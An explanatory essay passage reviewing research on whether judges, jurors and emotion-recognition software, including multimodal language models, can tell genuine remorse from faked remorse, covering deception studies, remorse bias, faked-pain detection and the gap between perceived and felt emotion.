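None of these experiments tested whether people can recognise real remorse. The researchers wrote or staged the defendant's emotion, so they could measure whether it changed a verdict but not whether participants could tell real remorse from fake. Van Doorn and Kunst scored the quality of each experiment from zero to five, and half scored one or zero. Six experiments found no effect of remorse on sentencing, but that is not good evidence that it has none. Small experiments often miss real effects, and only six of all those scored had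 at least 50 people in each condition.

It is also unclear whether judges would behave like the students. A student who has read a short summary of a robbery has little to judge by except the defendant's tears, while a judge also has the defendant's record and probably several reports. Van Doorn and Kunst suggest that people with more information may rely less on emotional cues. That is plausible, but researchers would need to test it on judges.

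### Jurors deciding between life and death

The Capital Jury Project's interviews show that many jurors who served in American death penalty cases held a lack of remorse against the defendant. A more basic problem is how they decided that he lacked it. Many defendants do not testify, so jurors watch them sit at a table, sometimes for weeks, while other people talk.

Scott Sundby's *The Capital Jury and Absolution* (1998) found that jurors expected a defendant to show visible emotion as the prosecution presented the horrific details of the crime. When he did not, they took him to be arrogant, nonchalant or remorseless. But a defendant may sit still because his lawyer told him to, because he is on medication, because he has seen the photographs many times while preparing for the trial, or because he feels nothing. Jurors who have never heard him speak have little basis for choosing between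 these explanations.

The law professor Susan Bandes has criticised this reliance on demeanour for years. In *Remorse in courtroom is a tricky thing to judge* (2016), she compares it with the trial in Camus's novel *The Stranger*, where a prosecutor treats Meursault's failure to cry at his mother's funeral as evidence of heartlessness. She argues that we expect offenders to look remorseful even though we are bad at recognising remorse, and that failing to look it can be fatal. Her article appeared the year after a jury sentenced Dzhokhar Tsarnaev to death for the Boston Marathon bombing, and jurors cited his lack of remorse. Given the crime, a jury might well have sentenced him to death however he looked, so Bandes's argument matters more in cases where the jury is closely divided.

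Juries also allow a comparison that the interviews with judges could not, because several people watch the same defendant. In an interview with WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network, Bandes described research by William Bowers and colleagues on how jurors saw Black defendants. White jurors would find a defendant arrogant and cold, while Black jurors at the same trial saw him quite differently. Since they had all watched the same man, differences in his behaviour cannot explain the disagreement.

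The research does not show which group was right. Jurors gave their accounts after the trial, when those who had voted for death had a reason to remember the defendant as cold and those who had voted for life had a reason to remember the opposite. Still, a defendant's sentence may have depended on who was on the jury.

### How far research on lying applies

The best-known figures on how well people judge sincerity come from research on lying. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from more than 24,000 people who had tried to distinguish lies from truths without special training or equipment. The participants were right 54% of the time on average, when guessing would usually have scored 50%. They identified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. People whose jobs expose them to lies,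 such as police officers, did no better than anyone else.

A judge with the same success rates would learn little from hearing a defendant apologise. Suppose that 1,000 defendants say they are sorry and half of them mean it. The judge would believe 305 of the 500 sincere defendants and 265 of the 500 insincere ones. If the judge finds a defendant convincing, the estimated chance that the defendant is sincere should therefore rise only from 50% to about 54%.

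Real judges could be more accurate than the people in the lying studies, most of whom were judging strangers from a short statement. A judge may know how a defendant has behaved for months and can compare what he says in court with what he told the police. But judges could also be less accurate, because a defendant facing prison has much more reason to lie convincingly than a volunteer in an experiment, and may have practised his apology with a lawyer. The judges in the American interviews also seemed more suspicious than the average volunteer, so they may make a different mix of mistakes.

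Judging remorse also differs from judging whether someone is lying, because remorse can be partial, whereas a statement in most experiments on lying is either true or false. Laboratory studies of real and faked remorse come closer to what a judge has to decide, although they use volunteers instead of defendants awaiting sentence.

No study has measured how accurately judges recognise remorse in real defendants. The 54% figure gives good reason to doubt a judge who claims to spot fakers easily, but it doesn't measure how often that judge is wrong. The evidence supports the narrower criticism that judges contradict one another about what remorse looks like, that some are more confident than their experience can justify, and that things other than remorse affect whom they believe.

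### Who is misread

Judges and juries probably misread remorse more often in some defendants than in others. People with mental illness are an obvious example, because a disorder can alter both what they feel and how they show it. All the Connecticut judges told Zhong and colleagues that they would assess such a defendant differently. But they tended to treat mental illness as something a person either has or does not have, and few distinguished between disorders or degrees of severity. A defendant whose illness is undiagnosed, or who chooses not to tell the court about it, would therefore get no allowance.

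Making allowance for mental illness can also be unhelpful. Many judges said they would largely disregard a mentally ill defendant's remorse or lack of it. This protects someone who cannot show remorse, but a defendant who is ill and truly sorry loses the credit a healthy person would get. Medication can make remorse hard to judge too. One judge knew that side effects can leave people in "zombie-like states", and another began by asking what drugs the defendant was taking. A judge who does not ask may not realise that a defendant's blank face could be a side effect.

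Judges disagreed about whether psychiatrists could help. Some thought that psychiatrists' training made them better at spotting faked remorse. Others doubted that anyone could vouch for deep remorse after an hour's meeting. Zhong and colleagues suggest limiting psychiatrists to explaining how a disorder or drug affects the way a person comes across, and leaving the court to decide whether the person is remorseful. This seems sensible, because psychiatrists study those effects. Zhong and colleagues accept that, without an agreed way to measure remorse, psychiatrists could be as biased as anyone else.

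In many American courts, judges form their first impression of a defendant from a pre-sentence report. A probation officer writes the report and often recommends a sentence in it. Berryessa interviewed 151 probation officers about how they assess remorse. One said that whether a defendant is remorseful matters more in a report than the person's background. According to Criminal Legal News, the diagnoses officers discussed most included autism, schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and addiction.

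Greberman and Berryessa describe how the officers interpreted such diagnoses in different ways. Some recognised that a diagnosis might keep a person from showing remorse in the usual way, but were unsure how to assess remorse shown differently. Others wondered whether the symptoms prevented true remorse from developing. Some thought that people with psychiatric diagnoses were unpredictable, and distrusted any remorse they showed. One officer could therefore give an autistic defendant with a flat voice the benefit of the doubt, while another might not believe him even if he cried.

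Berryessa used these interviews to explain what she calls remorse bias. It begins when officers see features they associate with violence, such as being male, belonging to a gang, or having a long criminal record or a history of drug misuse. They then tend to blame the crime on the defendant's personality instead of his circumstances. They also find it harder to empathise with someone whose life is unlike theirs, and some female officers said they struggled to read men's emotions. As a result, officers doubt the defendant's remorse, describe it negatively in the report and recommend a harsher sentence. The report may then shape the judge's impression of the defendant, and the judge may treat it as independent support for that impression.

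Greberman and Berryessa have since developed a similar model for judges, based on their 61 interviews. They conclude that this bias may most affect defendants whom people already stereotype as criminals (Rutgers School of Criminal Justice, *New Research Examines “Remorse Bias” in Legal Decision-Making*, 2026). Berryessa has begun teaching judges about the bias, including in a webinar for the National Judicial College (Rutgers School of Criminal Justice, *Evidence in Action*, 2026).

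The model is a plausible account of how judges go wrong, but interviews cannot show how often they do or how much the bias adds to a sentence. The abstract of Berryessa's review article, *Remorse Bias in Legal Decision-Making* (2026), describes the bias as discounting a defendant's true feelings as disingenuous. The researchers could not show that this had happened, because they interviewed only the people doing the judging and so could not know whether the defendants' feelings were true. Some of the features are also more relevant than others. A judge who has heard the same man apologise for four burglaries has some reason to doubt the fifth apology, but no reason to doubt it because he is male.

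The case that judges misread Black defendants also relies partly on inference. In *Remorse Bias*, Hanan (2018) starts from research showing that people unconsciously associate African Americans with crime, and asks whether judges are likely to see Black defendants' remorse as insincere. Because the signs of remorse are so ambiguous, such associations could easily influence a judge. Hanan's opening example is Brock Turner, a white student convicted of sexual assault, whose lenient sentence caused an outcry in 2016. The judge spent over a tenth of his spoken explanation crediting the remorse Turner had expressed in a statement he read aloud. One case cannot show how the judge would have treated a Black student who read the same words. The disagreement between Black and white jurors is more direct evidence that race affects these judgments, although it doesn't cover judges.

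Cultural misunderstandings can be easier to identify, because a judge can learn what a gesture means to the person making it. Bandes told WPR about Canadian judges who had for years taken some defendants to be remorseless because they avoided eye contact. At a training workshop, the judges learned that Aboriginal people had been brought up to consider it rude and aggressive to look someone in the eye. One judge realised that he had in effect been imposing a "sentencing tax" on people who avoided his gaze, and learned to stop using eye contact to judge remorse. It would be no better to assume that Aboriginal defendants who look away are remorseful, because some will look away for other reasons.

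Lawyers make defendants harder to read, sometimes deliberately. Scott and Bolkas said that their lawyers encouraged them to act, but other lawyers tell clients to say nothing. Greberman and Berryessa explain that expressing remorse can amount to admitting guilt and can damage an appeal. A defendant who stays silent on this advice shows the judge no signs of remorse, and according to Zhong and colleagues, many of the Connecticut judges took the absence of such signs as evidence that the defendant felt none.

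Defendants who do speak can seem insincere because of how they word or deliver their apology. One Connecticut judge thought that "I am sorry about what happened" was less sincere than "I am sorry for what I did". But a cautious lawyer might recommend the vaguer wording because it admits less. Judges also complained of "rote remorse" in a lawyer's language, recited as if from a card. Yet a frightened defendant who is truly sorry might well write his apology with his lawyer's help and read it out badly. Several of the judges Greberman and Berryessa interviewed knew that the courtroom makes emotion hard to express. They mentioned that the judge sits above the defendant and that many defendants have few relatives there to support them.

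### Whether conduct is a better guide

Judges can reply to this criticism that they don't decide whether someone is remorseful by watching him cry. When SBS put the offenders' stories to Judge Jeanette Morrish of the County Court of Victoria, she said that judges look for evidence, not a performance, and that tears on the day will not necessarily make any difference. Many of the judges Rossmanith and colleagues interviewed also wanted evidence from outside the courtroom. In Connecticut, judges considered whether a defendant had paid the victim back, started treatment, obeyed court orders or behaved well in jail.

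Judging remorse by what defendants do, rather than how they look, has some advantages. Six months of drug treatment is harder to fake than tears in court, and the clinic will have records. The prosecution can challenge a claim that the defendant repaid the money, but it can hardly challenge a judge's feeling that he looked sorry. Judges will also probably agree more often about whether a payment was made than about what a lowered head means. And if remorse matters because it makes people less likely to reoffend, sustained efforts to change may be more useful to a judge than any evidence of what the defendant feels.

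Judges can also find it hard to tell what a defendant's conduct means. One Connecticut judge said that "paying one's way out of a problem" does not necessarily show true remorse. A wealthy fraudster can repay his victims in an afternoon, while a cleaner who stole from her employer may need years. Someone in jail awaiting sentence cannot volunteer at a food bank, as someone on bail can. If a judge treats these acts as signs of remorse without considering who was able to do them, richer defendants and those on bail will seem more remorseful than others.

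Judges also consider more than conduct. Many in New South Wales wanted to see remorse in court as well, and one in Connecticut combined a defendant's words, delivery and attitude into a single impression. Nobody has measured how judges respond when these conflict, for example when a defendant has repaid everything but looks bored in court. The closest evidence is Silver and Berryessa's experiment, in which making amends had a smaller effect on sentences than remorseful words or a remorseful manner, each compared with no remorse. Van Doorn and Kunst point out that the experimenters did not compare the kinds of remorse directly with one another, and the participants were not judges. But if judges respond in the same way, a defendant who cries and repays nothing might receive a lighter sentence than one who repays everything but looks bored.

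## Whether remorse shows in the face, voice and body

Even a well-trained judge or good software can detect remorse from a defendant's manner only if people who feel it behave differently from people who fake it. Human observers are poor at telling the two apart, but they may be missing real differences. Researchers have therefore filmed people believed to be feeling or faking an emotion and examined the recordings in detail.

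### Students describing real wrongs

A 2011 study led by Leanne ten Brinke at the University of British Columbia was the first to compare real and faked remorse. According to UBC Okanagan News' *Crocodile tears*, the researchers filmed 31 undergraduates describing things they had actually done wrong, with either genuine or faked remorse. They then coded the emotions shown in the upper and lower face in nearly 300,000 frames.

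Students who were faking remorse showed a wider range of emotions and were more likely to show anger and contempt. They also hesitated more when they spoke. Their expressions tended to jump straight between positive and negative emotions, especially in the lower face, whereas students who were sorry usually returned to a neutral expression in between. The researchers attributed this to faked remorse being a mix of deliberate expressions and real feelings that slip out.

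The wrongs were real, but only the students could say which ones they were sorry for, so "genuine" remorse meant only remorse that a student reported. The 300,000 frames also make the study sound larger than it was, because thousands of frames of one student still show only one person's behaviour. With so many things to compare, some differences will probably appear by chance. Seven emotions in two halves of the face would allow 14 comparisons. If these were independent and faking changed nothing, at least one would still pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance about half the time.

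A real defendant may also have more to be emotional about than a student recalling an old wrong. Within a minute he can be truly sorry for his victim, angry with the friend who talked him into the robbery and afraid of prison, which would look like faking by the students' standard.

Even if the differences are real, they are differences between averages, which can be of little use for judging one person. Researchers often express such a difference as an effect size, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people vary within each group. Suppose that sincere people show three different emotions on average while apologising, fakers show four, and the standard deviation is two in both groups. The effect size is then 0.5, which psychologists conventionally call medium. If the scores follow a bell curve and half the people are faking, the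 best rule is to call anyone who scores above 3.5 a faker, which would be right about 60% of the time. An effect size of 0.8, conventionally a large one, would raise that to 66%. Reaching 90% would require an effect size of about 2.6.

*Exploring remorse behaviors*, a University of Alabama thesis, describes a larger study that also covered exaggerated remorse. On video, 134 students told a story about harming someone. Some regretted the harm and others did not. When they retold the story, the students who felt remorse had to exaggerate it and the others had to feign it. Coders looked for 25 behaviours associated with remorse or deception, but most of them were rare.

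In the first recordings, students who were sorry were more likely to admit guilt, express empathy and promise not to do it again. When students exaggerated or feigned remorse, they expressed more empathy and made more such promises, while smiling less and making fewer excuses. Students could therefore produce two of the signs of real remorse on request. The differences were small enough that a judge might not notice them, according to the thesis. Some of the changes may have come from practice rather than performing, because the performance was always the second telling.

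The students who exaggerated are a particular problem for automating the judgment. A defendant who is sorry may still exaggerate his remorse, perhaps because his lawyer has advised him to cry. Software that learned to detect exaggerated remorse would flag him along with a defendant who was faking it entirely.

The thesis also includes a survey of 56 judges. To judge remorse, they relied more on evidence such as criminal history, admissions of guilt and apologies to the victim than on crying or a bowed head. But the sign they most commonly used to spot feigned remorse was looking away, which research has not linked to deception. They would have done better to stick to another strategy they endorsed, comparing what a defendant says about remorse with what he did before coming to court.

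In *The elusive moral construct*, Baker (2018) again looked for behavioural cues to remorse, at the University of British Columbia, and found none. Baker attributed this to the experiments' low stakes, which gave participants little reason to feel or fake remorse strongly. Yet observers rated genuine and false remorse differently for sincerity and for how likely the person was to reoffend, so they may have responded to something that the coding missed. Nobody yet has a list of signs that a court could use, though the failed search does not show that no signs exist.

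### Killers who appealed for help

If low stakes are the problem, researchers can study people with a great deal to lose. *Cry Me a River* (ten Brinke and Porter, 2012) uses television footage of 78 people pleading for the return of a missing relative or for help in finding a relative's killer. Courts later convicted 35 of them of involvement in the relative's death. The study included these people only if the evidence against them was overwhelming, such as the victim's blood, security footage or a confession that led police to the body. For most of the other 43, a court had convicted someone else on similar evidence.

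The killers' faces differed from the innocent relatives' faces. The first two rows of this table cover the direct appeal, in which 52 of the 78 people asked the missing person, an abductor or the public to act. The other two rows cover the whole plea. The last column, calculated from ten Brinke and Porter's counts, shows how many people an observer would classify correctly using only that row's sign.

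| Sign of lying | Killers | Innocent relatives | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise in the upper face | 15 of 26 | 5 of 26 | 69% |
| Happiness in the lower face, such as a smirk | 13 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 63% |
| Disgust in the lower face | 14 of 35 | 7 of 43 | 64% |
| No sadness in the upper face | 24 of 35 | 19 of 43 | 62% |

The surprise was probably a failed attempt to look sad. To look grief-stricken, a person has to raise only the inner ends of the eyebrows, which is hard to do deliberately, so liars tend to raise the whole brow. Ten Brinke and Porter combined the surprise and the smirk with two features of the wording and classified 90% of the direct appeals correctly.

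That figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the four signs that differed between the two kinds of pleader in these 52 people, then tested the combination on the same people. They call for tests on larger and different samples. They also report that a day's training improved a group of psychologists' accuracy at telling the two kinds of pleader apart from 46% to 81%. But the trainees had discussed the findings from these same videos, so they had in effect seen some of the answers.

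Some of the best-known signs did not help distinguish honest appeals from deceptive ones. Microexpressions, which last a fifth of a second or less, were rare and about as common in both. The only full-face ones came from two innocent relatives. Ten Brinke and Porter found no reliable difference in eye contact or speaking speed, and most people made too few hand gestures to analyse. The killers did not hesitate more either, although the students who faked remorse did. Hesitation may depend as much on how well someone has prepared as on whether they are sincere.

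The pleas have much better ground truth than the studies of remorse, but a conviction establishes who was involved in the killing, not how that person feels about it. A man can lie about where his wife is and still be horrified that he killed her. Ten Brinke and Porter suggest that the killers' disgust might have been revulsion at the murder, lingering disgust with the victim, or shame at what they had done. If it was shame, the same expression would be evidence both that the man was lying in his plea and that he was remorseful about the murder.

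### Real and acted tears

*The Damaging Effects of Perceived Crocodile Tears for a Crier's Image* (van Roeyen, Riem and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could tell real tears from acted ones. The 202 participants watched eight silent YouTube clips, each two to seven seconds long, four of actors crying and four of people crying for real. They were right 57% of the time, recognising 62% of the real tears but only 52% of the acted ones. Like participants in studies of lying, they tended to believe what they saw.

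Viewers then rated each person on scales from 1 to 100. Their average rating for reliability was 55 when they believed the tears and 27 when they did not. Whether the tears were real made hardly any difference, with averages of 43 for the real criers and 41 for the actors. Doubt may not have caused the low ratings, since a viewer who disliked someone's face might have been more ready to call the tears fake.

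Longer clips might not have helped, because an actor's tears can come from real sadness that has nothing to do with the scene. Van Roeyen and colleagues explain that some actors cry by reliving a painful memory, a technique called deep acting. A defendant can do the same without training, by thinking about his children while his lawyer describes the victim.

### Muscles that were supposed not to lie

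The hope of detecting false emotion from the face goes back to the nineteenth century, when Charles Darwin, drawing on the French neurologist Duchenne, suggested that the muscles hardest to control voluntarily may reveal what a person feels. The famous example is the smile. Anyone can pull up the corners of the mouth, but researchers long thought that only real enjoyment also contracted the muscle around the eyes, which raises the cheeks and crinkles the skin. They called a smile with both movements a Duchenne smile.

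Zloteanu and Krumhuber (2021), in *Expression Authenticity*, report that neither laboratory research nor studies of everyday behaviour gave strong support to the idea of such "reliable muscles", and that people can produce expressions that look genuine. *Dynamic Displays Enhance the Ability to Discriminate Genuine and Posed Facial Expressions* (Namba, Kabir and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that raised cheeks in a smile are linked more to the strength of the expression than to pleasure. Someone faking a broad smile may therefore crinkle their eyes, while someone who is quietly pleased may not.

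Some of the earlier research was also partly circular. Zloteanu and Krumhuber describe studies in which researchers chose examples of genuine expressions by looking for the supposed marker. An observer who has learned the marker will do well in such a study whatever the people in the pictures felt. Researchers can instead label an expression by how it came about, for example by filming people's reactions to a real event, but they must then assume that the event produced the emotion. *Recognition of Authentic Happy and Sad Facial Expressions*, a 2025 study of Chinese schoolchildren, still describes the Duchenne marker as a signature of spontaneous happiness.

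This approach would suit remorse poorly even if the smile had proved reliable, because researchers know much less about unhappy faces than happy ones. *A Call for the Empirical Investigation of Tear Stimuli* (2020) notes that research on genuine sadness is limited compared with research on happiness.

How a face moves may be more informative than which muscles it uses. Namba and colleagues used footage of people secretly recorded in an earlier experiment while they watched emotional films alone, and footage of the same people posing the emotions on request. They asked 58 viewers whether the person was really feeling each emotion. Viewers said yes to 75% of the genuine expressions and 31% of the posed ones in moving clips, but to 66% and 59% in still pictures, so their ability to tell the two apart came mostly from movement.

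Of the four emotions tested, sadness is the closest to remorse, and seeing it in motion did little to help viewers tell genuine from posed expressions. Viewers accepted 63% of genuine sadness and 32% of posed sadness as real in moving clips, compared with 59% and 34% in stills. In both formats, they rejected more than a third of the genuine sadness. Their task was also easier than a judge's, because the people posing had only to express an emotion, not to fool anyone. Only two people supplied the expressions for each emotion, so the results could reflect how well those two acted.

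Preparation also affects how genuine an expression looks. Zloteanu, Krumhuber and Richardson (2018), in *Detecting Genuine and Deliberate Displays of Surprise in Static and Dynamic Faces*, filmed people startled by a jack-in-the-box, people faking surprise without preparation, and people faking it just after the toy had startled them. Viewers were fairly good at telling genuine surprise from fake, but the type of expression affected how genuine it seemed and how accurately they judged it. A defendant has months to prepare, and may be able to draw on real remorse he has felt about something else.

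### Software that detected faked pain

The best case for machines comes from research on pain, which doctors sometimes suspect patients of faking. Littlewort, Bartlett and Lee (2009), in *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions Displayed During Posed and Genuine Pain*, filmed 26 students with one arm in water for a minute at a time. In one condition the water was a comfortable 20°C, and the students had to convince an expert that they were in pain. In another it was a painfully cold 3°C. When 170 untrained observers watched the videos and guessed which pain was real, they were right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

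The software worked in two stages. First, 20 detectors measured facial actions, such as a lowered brow or a dropped jaw, in every frame. The researchers had trained these detectors on other people's faces, using a standard system that breaks expressions down into 46 component movements. A human expert needs about two hours to code one minute of video, so software can measure far more. Second, another program learned which patterns in the measurements distinguished real pain from faked pain. It had only two answers to choose between, whereas emotion-recognition software has to label a face with an emotion such as sadness or anger.

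The software scored 88% on students it had not learned from. Comparing this with the observers' 49% is a little unfair to the observers, because the software's score is for choosing between a real clip and a faked one. That is easier than judging a single clip, as the observers did, and a judge never has a matching pair to compare.

A later study, *Automatic Decoding of Facial Movement Reveals Deceptive Pain Expressions* (Bartlett, Littlewort and colleagues, 2014), again found that people did no better than chance at telling real pain from faked pain. Training raised their accuracy to 55%, while the software reached 85%. Real and faked pain typically involve the same muscles but differ in how the face moves, according to UC San Diego's *computers spot false faces better than people*. Kang Lee, one of the researchers, says in the University at Buffalo's *OUCH! Computer system spots fake expressions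 of pain better than people* (2014) that the computer is much better at spotting subtle differences between voluntary and involuntary movements.

This is strong evidence that a face can carry information that people miss, so judges' poor record at reading remorse does not rule out a machine doing it. People may detect more than their scores suggest, however. In *Unveiling the Truth in Pain* (2025), viewers rated genuine expressions as showing more intense pain but faked ones as more expressive, so their ratings separated the two indirectly. The software's results also need wider testing. Sooriyaarachchi and Jiang (2026), in *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment*, note that most research on detecting pain trains and tests its software within a single dataset, which cannot show whether the software would work as well on other people filmed elsewhere.

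### Why remorse is harder than pain

Researchers know which arm was in the ice water because they filled the tank, so they don't have to take the student's word for it. That gave the software correctly labelled examples to learn from and let the researchers count its mistakes. People can learn from such labels too. Littlewort and colleagues cite research in which observers improved substantially once someone told them which of their answers were wrong. No experimenter can set remorse to a known level, and if nobody knows which judgments of remorse were wrong, neither a judge nor a program can learn from them.

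Pain loses much of this advantage outside the laboratory. Sooriyaarachchi and Jiang describe patients' own reports as the gold standard for assessing pain, so a doctor who doubts a patient's back pain has no independent measure to check, such as water temperature, just as a court has none for a defendant's remorse. But pain still has a recognisable expression, because different painful events activate a fairly consistent set of facial movements. Remorse is not among the seven emotions that ten Brinke's team coded, and it consists partly of beliefs, such as the belief that one is to blame. There is no reason to expect such a belief to have its own facial movement.

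Pain from cold water is also a short physical reaction that starts soon after the arm goes in, so researchers know which minute of video to examine. Remorse can last for years without being on a person's mind at every moment. A man who has lain awake over his crime for months may spend his sentencing hearing trying to follow the lawyers. An analysis of video from that morning may correctly find no distress in his face even though he is remorseful.

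The students faking pain were also easier to catch than many defendants would be, because they faked it before they had felt the ice water. Littlewort and colleagues filmed a second group who felt the real pain first, but left them out of the analysis because faking a pain one has just felt is a fundamentally different task. Defendants are often more like the second group, since most people have been sorry for something and can remember how it felt.

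Most importantly, a student with an arm in comfortable water was not in pain, but a defendant who fakes remorse may be in real distress about something else, as Sonia Scott was about her children. Software as good as the pain detector might have correctly classified her distress as real, but classifying it as remorse for the robbery would still have been wrong.

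## Automated emotion recognition and what people really feel

The developers of the pain software knew which students had an arm in ice water. Developers of emotion-recognition systems rarely know anything so definite about the people in their recordings, so they usually ask other people to watch, listen or read and say what emotion they notice. Researchers call what these observers report *perceived emotion*, and what the person reports feeling *felt emotion*. A court assessing remorse wants to know what the defendant feels, but most tests of these systems measure how well they predict what observers perceive.

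### How a system learns to label emotion

Automated emotion recognition starts with recordings. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists images and video, speech, written text and bodily signals such as heart activity among the usual materials.

Observers then label each recording. For *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) had at least three raters read each of 58,009 Reddit comments and choose from 27 emotions or "neutral". The raters did not know who had written a comment or which part of Reddit it came from. Before training a program on the comments, the researchers discarded any label that only one rater had chosen. The program was therefore trained to predict the emotions that at least two strangers had seen in each comment.

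In training, a program produces an answer for each example, compares it with the label and adjusts its internal settings to bring the two closer. Demszky and colleagues used 80% of the labelled comments for training and kept 10% back for the final test. In older systems, researchers chose which features of a face or voice the program measured, whereas later programs learned useful features from the data. Many developers now start with a large language model, which has already learned from huge amounts of text, and often from images and sound, and can name an emotion when asked without special training.

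Emotion recognition systems usually output a category or a score. Many use the psychologist Paul Ekman's six categories: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Others score *valence*, from unpleasant to pleasant, and *arousal* or *activation*, from calm to excited. If remorse is not on a system's list of categories, the system will give a remorseful defendant another label, such as sad, afraid or neutral.

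Because the system is tested on the same kind of labels it was trained on, a high score means that it agrees with observers. Suppose observers watch defendants and label each one remorseful or not, and they are right 60% of the time. A system that matches their labels 90% of the time will be right about the defendants only 58% of the time if its disagreements with the observers are unrelated to their mistakes.

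*EmoNet-Face* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested emotion recognition on faces made by an image generator, so there was nobody in the pictures to feel anything. People with psychology degrees rated 2,500 pictures for 40 emotions and related states, including shame and embarrassment. The raters agreed only weakly, averaging 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers' own system agreed with the raters about as well as they agreed with one another, which the researchers describe as expert-level performance. The system had learned how faces look to people, but this does not show that it can tell what a real person feels.

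### How well current systems predict the labels

General-purpose models make many mistakes even when scored against observers' labels. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested 20 multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, on 11,072 pictures of faces from four standard collections. Each model chose from a list of expressions. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the label 62% of the time, compared with about 13% for guessing. Most models recognised happiness in over 70% of the faces labelled happy but missed nearly all the contempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on contempt, recognising it in 20% of the faces with that label.

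OpenAI's GPT-5 scored only 23% overall, largely because it tended to label blurry pictures "neutral". Zhang and colleagues treat this as a weakness, and on their test it was. In a courtroom, though, labelling a poor image "neutral" would be safer than labelling it "contempt".

*E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a harder task, using 12,314 questions about 2,524 video clips. Some questions were about the emotions that people in the clips expressed, and others were about the emotions that the clips would evoke in a viewer. GPT-5.4 scored 58% on the multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions about evoked emotion, compared with 40% for random guessing. The paper also reports that models' results differed markedly between evoked and expressed emotion.

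The labelling method may have raised the models' scores. For one set of 400 clips, 15 volunteers rated each clip, and the researchers kept the 383 on which the volunteers agreed well. For the other clips, AI models drafted the labels and people checked them. GPT-5.4 was one of those models, so it was tested partly on labels it had helped to draft. Later models may well score higher on both benchmarks, but even a perfect score would show only that a model's answers match the labellers' judgements.

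### The dispute over facial expressions

Some psychologists doubt that better software would solve the problem, because they doubt that a face reveals what a person feels. Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They argued that a scowl is good evidence of anger only if angry people usually scowl and people who are not angry seldom do. In their view, the evidence supports neither condition. People scowl more often when angry than chance would predict, but they also express anger in many other ways, and they scowl when concentrating. Expressions also vary between cultures and situations.

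The second condition is easy to underestimate. Suppose a camera films a defendant for 1,000 minutes and he is angry for 100 of them. If he scowls during 40% of the angry minutes and 10% of the others, he will scowl for 40 minutes while angry and 90 minutes while not. Software that treats every scowl as anger will be wrong for more than two-thirds of the minutes he scowls, even though he is four times as likely to scowl when angry.

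Two theories of emotion underlie this disagreement. Basic emotion theory, which Ekman developed, holds that a small set of emotions evolved in all humans, each with its own bodily changes and facial expression. Barrett's theory of constructed emotion holds that the brain makes emotions by interpreting signals from the body using concepts learned from culture. If Barrett is right, there may be no single facial expression of anger for software to detect, and a single expression of remorse is even less likely.

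Defenders of the basic-emotion tradition replied that critics had concentrated on six stereotyped faces. In *Mapping the Passions*, published in the same journal issue as Barrett's review, Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues argued that people express dozens of emotions, often in blends and through the voice and body as well as the face. Demszky and colleagues, who drew on this work for their list of emotions, cite studies that distinguished 28 emotions in facial expressions and 24 in wordless sounds. In 2021 Cowen and others used software to analyse six million videos from 144 countries and found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar contexts around the world.

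This is a weaker answer to Barrett and colleagues' doubts about inferring one person's feelings than it is to the claim that expressions are meaningless, which they did not make. The 28 emotions are those observers can tell apart in faces, and the software in the video study had learned from observers' labels. Smiles may be common at weddings everywhere even if some smiling guests are not happy. A court has the harder task of deciding what one particular person feels.

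### Tests against people's own reports

More recent studies have compared systems' judgments with people's own reports of their emotions. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 American social media users to supply their own posts and label them with emotions from the GoEmotions list. Other people and five large language models then labelled the same 729 posts. The researchers compared these labels with the writers' own using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong labels and missed ones. The models averaged 0.40. People of the writer's age group, gender and race averaged 0.32, and people who differed from the writer on at least two of these averaged 0.28.

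The models therefore did better than people, though neither did well. Merging the 28 options into seven broad groups raised the models' score only to 0.54, so they often confused emotions from different groups, not just similar ones such as joy and excitement. The test was also easier than judging what someone feels, because authors labelled the emotions their posts expressed. A miserable author could correctly label a cheerful post as joyful.

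Observers did little better with customer-service conversations. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), agreement between participants' own emotion labels and observers' labels averaged 0.21, again on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some messages that participants had labelled as annoyed seemed neutral to the observers.

If observers' labels differ this much from people's own, a system trained on observers' labels may be poor at predicting how people label themselves. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested this in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*. They trained one program on voices and two on transcripts, using part of a collection of over 150,000 short podcast segments that observers had rated for activation and valence. They then tested the programs on different recordings, whose speakers had also rated themselves.

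One set contained 273 spoken monologues of about two minutes each, which the speakers rated immediately afterwards. The table shows how closely the predictions matched the two kinds of rating. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and a score near 0 means almost no relationship.

| Prediction | Match with observers | Match with speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, from the voice | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Valence, from the voice | 0.42 | 0.26 |
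| Activation, from the words | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Valence, from the words | 0.62 | 0.32 |

The rows for words show results for Longformer, and the other text program did about as well. The comparison is imperfect because observers rated short segments, while speakers rated the whole monologue. Still, the first row shows that the program could predict fairly well how worked up a speaker would sound to other people, but this was almost useless for predicting how worked up the speaker felt.

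The observers whose ratings were used to train the programs did not do much better. Agreement between their ratings of these speakers and the speakers' own was only 0.30 for valence, and there was none for activation. Further training on self-reports from another set of recordings barely helped the text programs and made the voice program much worse at predicting valence.

The programs came closer to the speakers' own ratings on the other set, which consisted of acted conversations. The voice program scored 0.53 for activation and 0.42 for valence. However, the actors had rated themselves while watching their own recordings, much as an observer would, and El-Tawil and colleagues think this is probably why their ratings were closer to the observers'.

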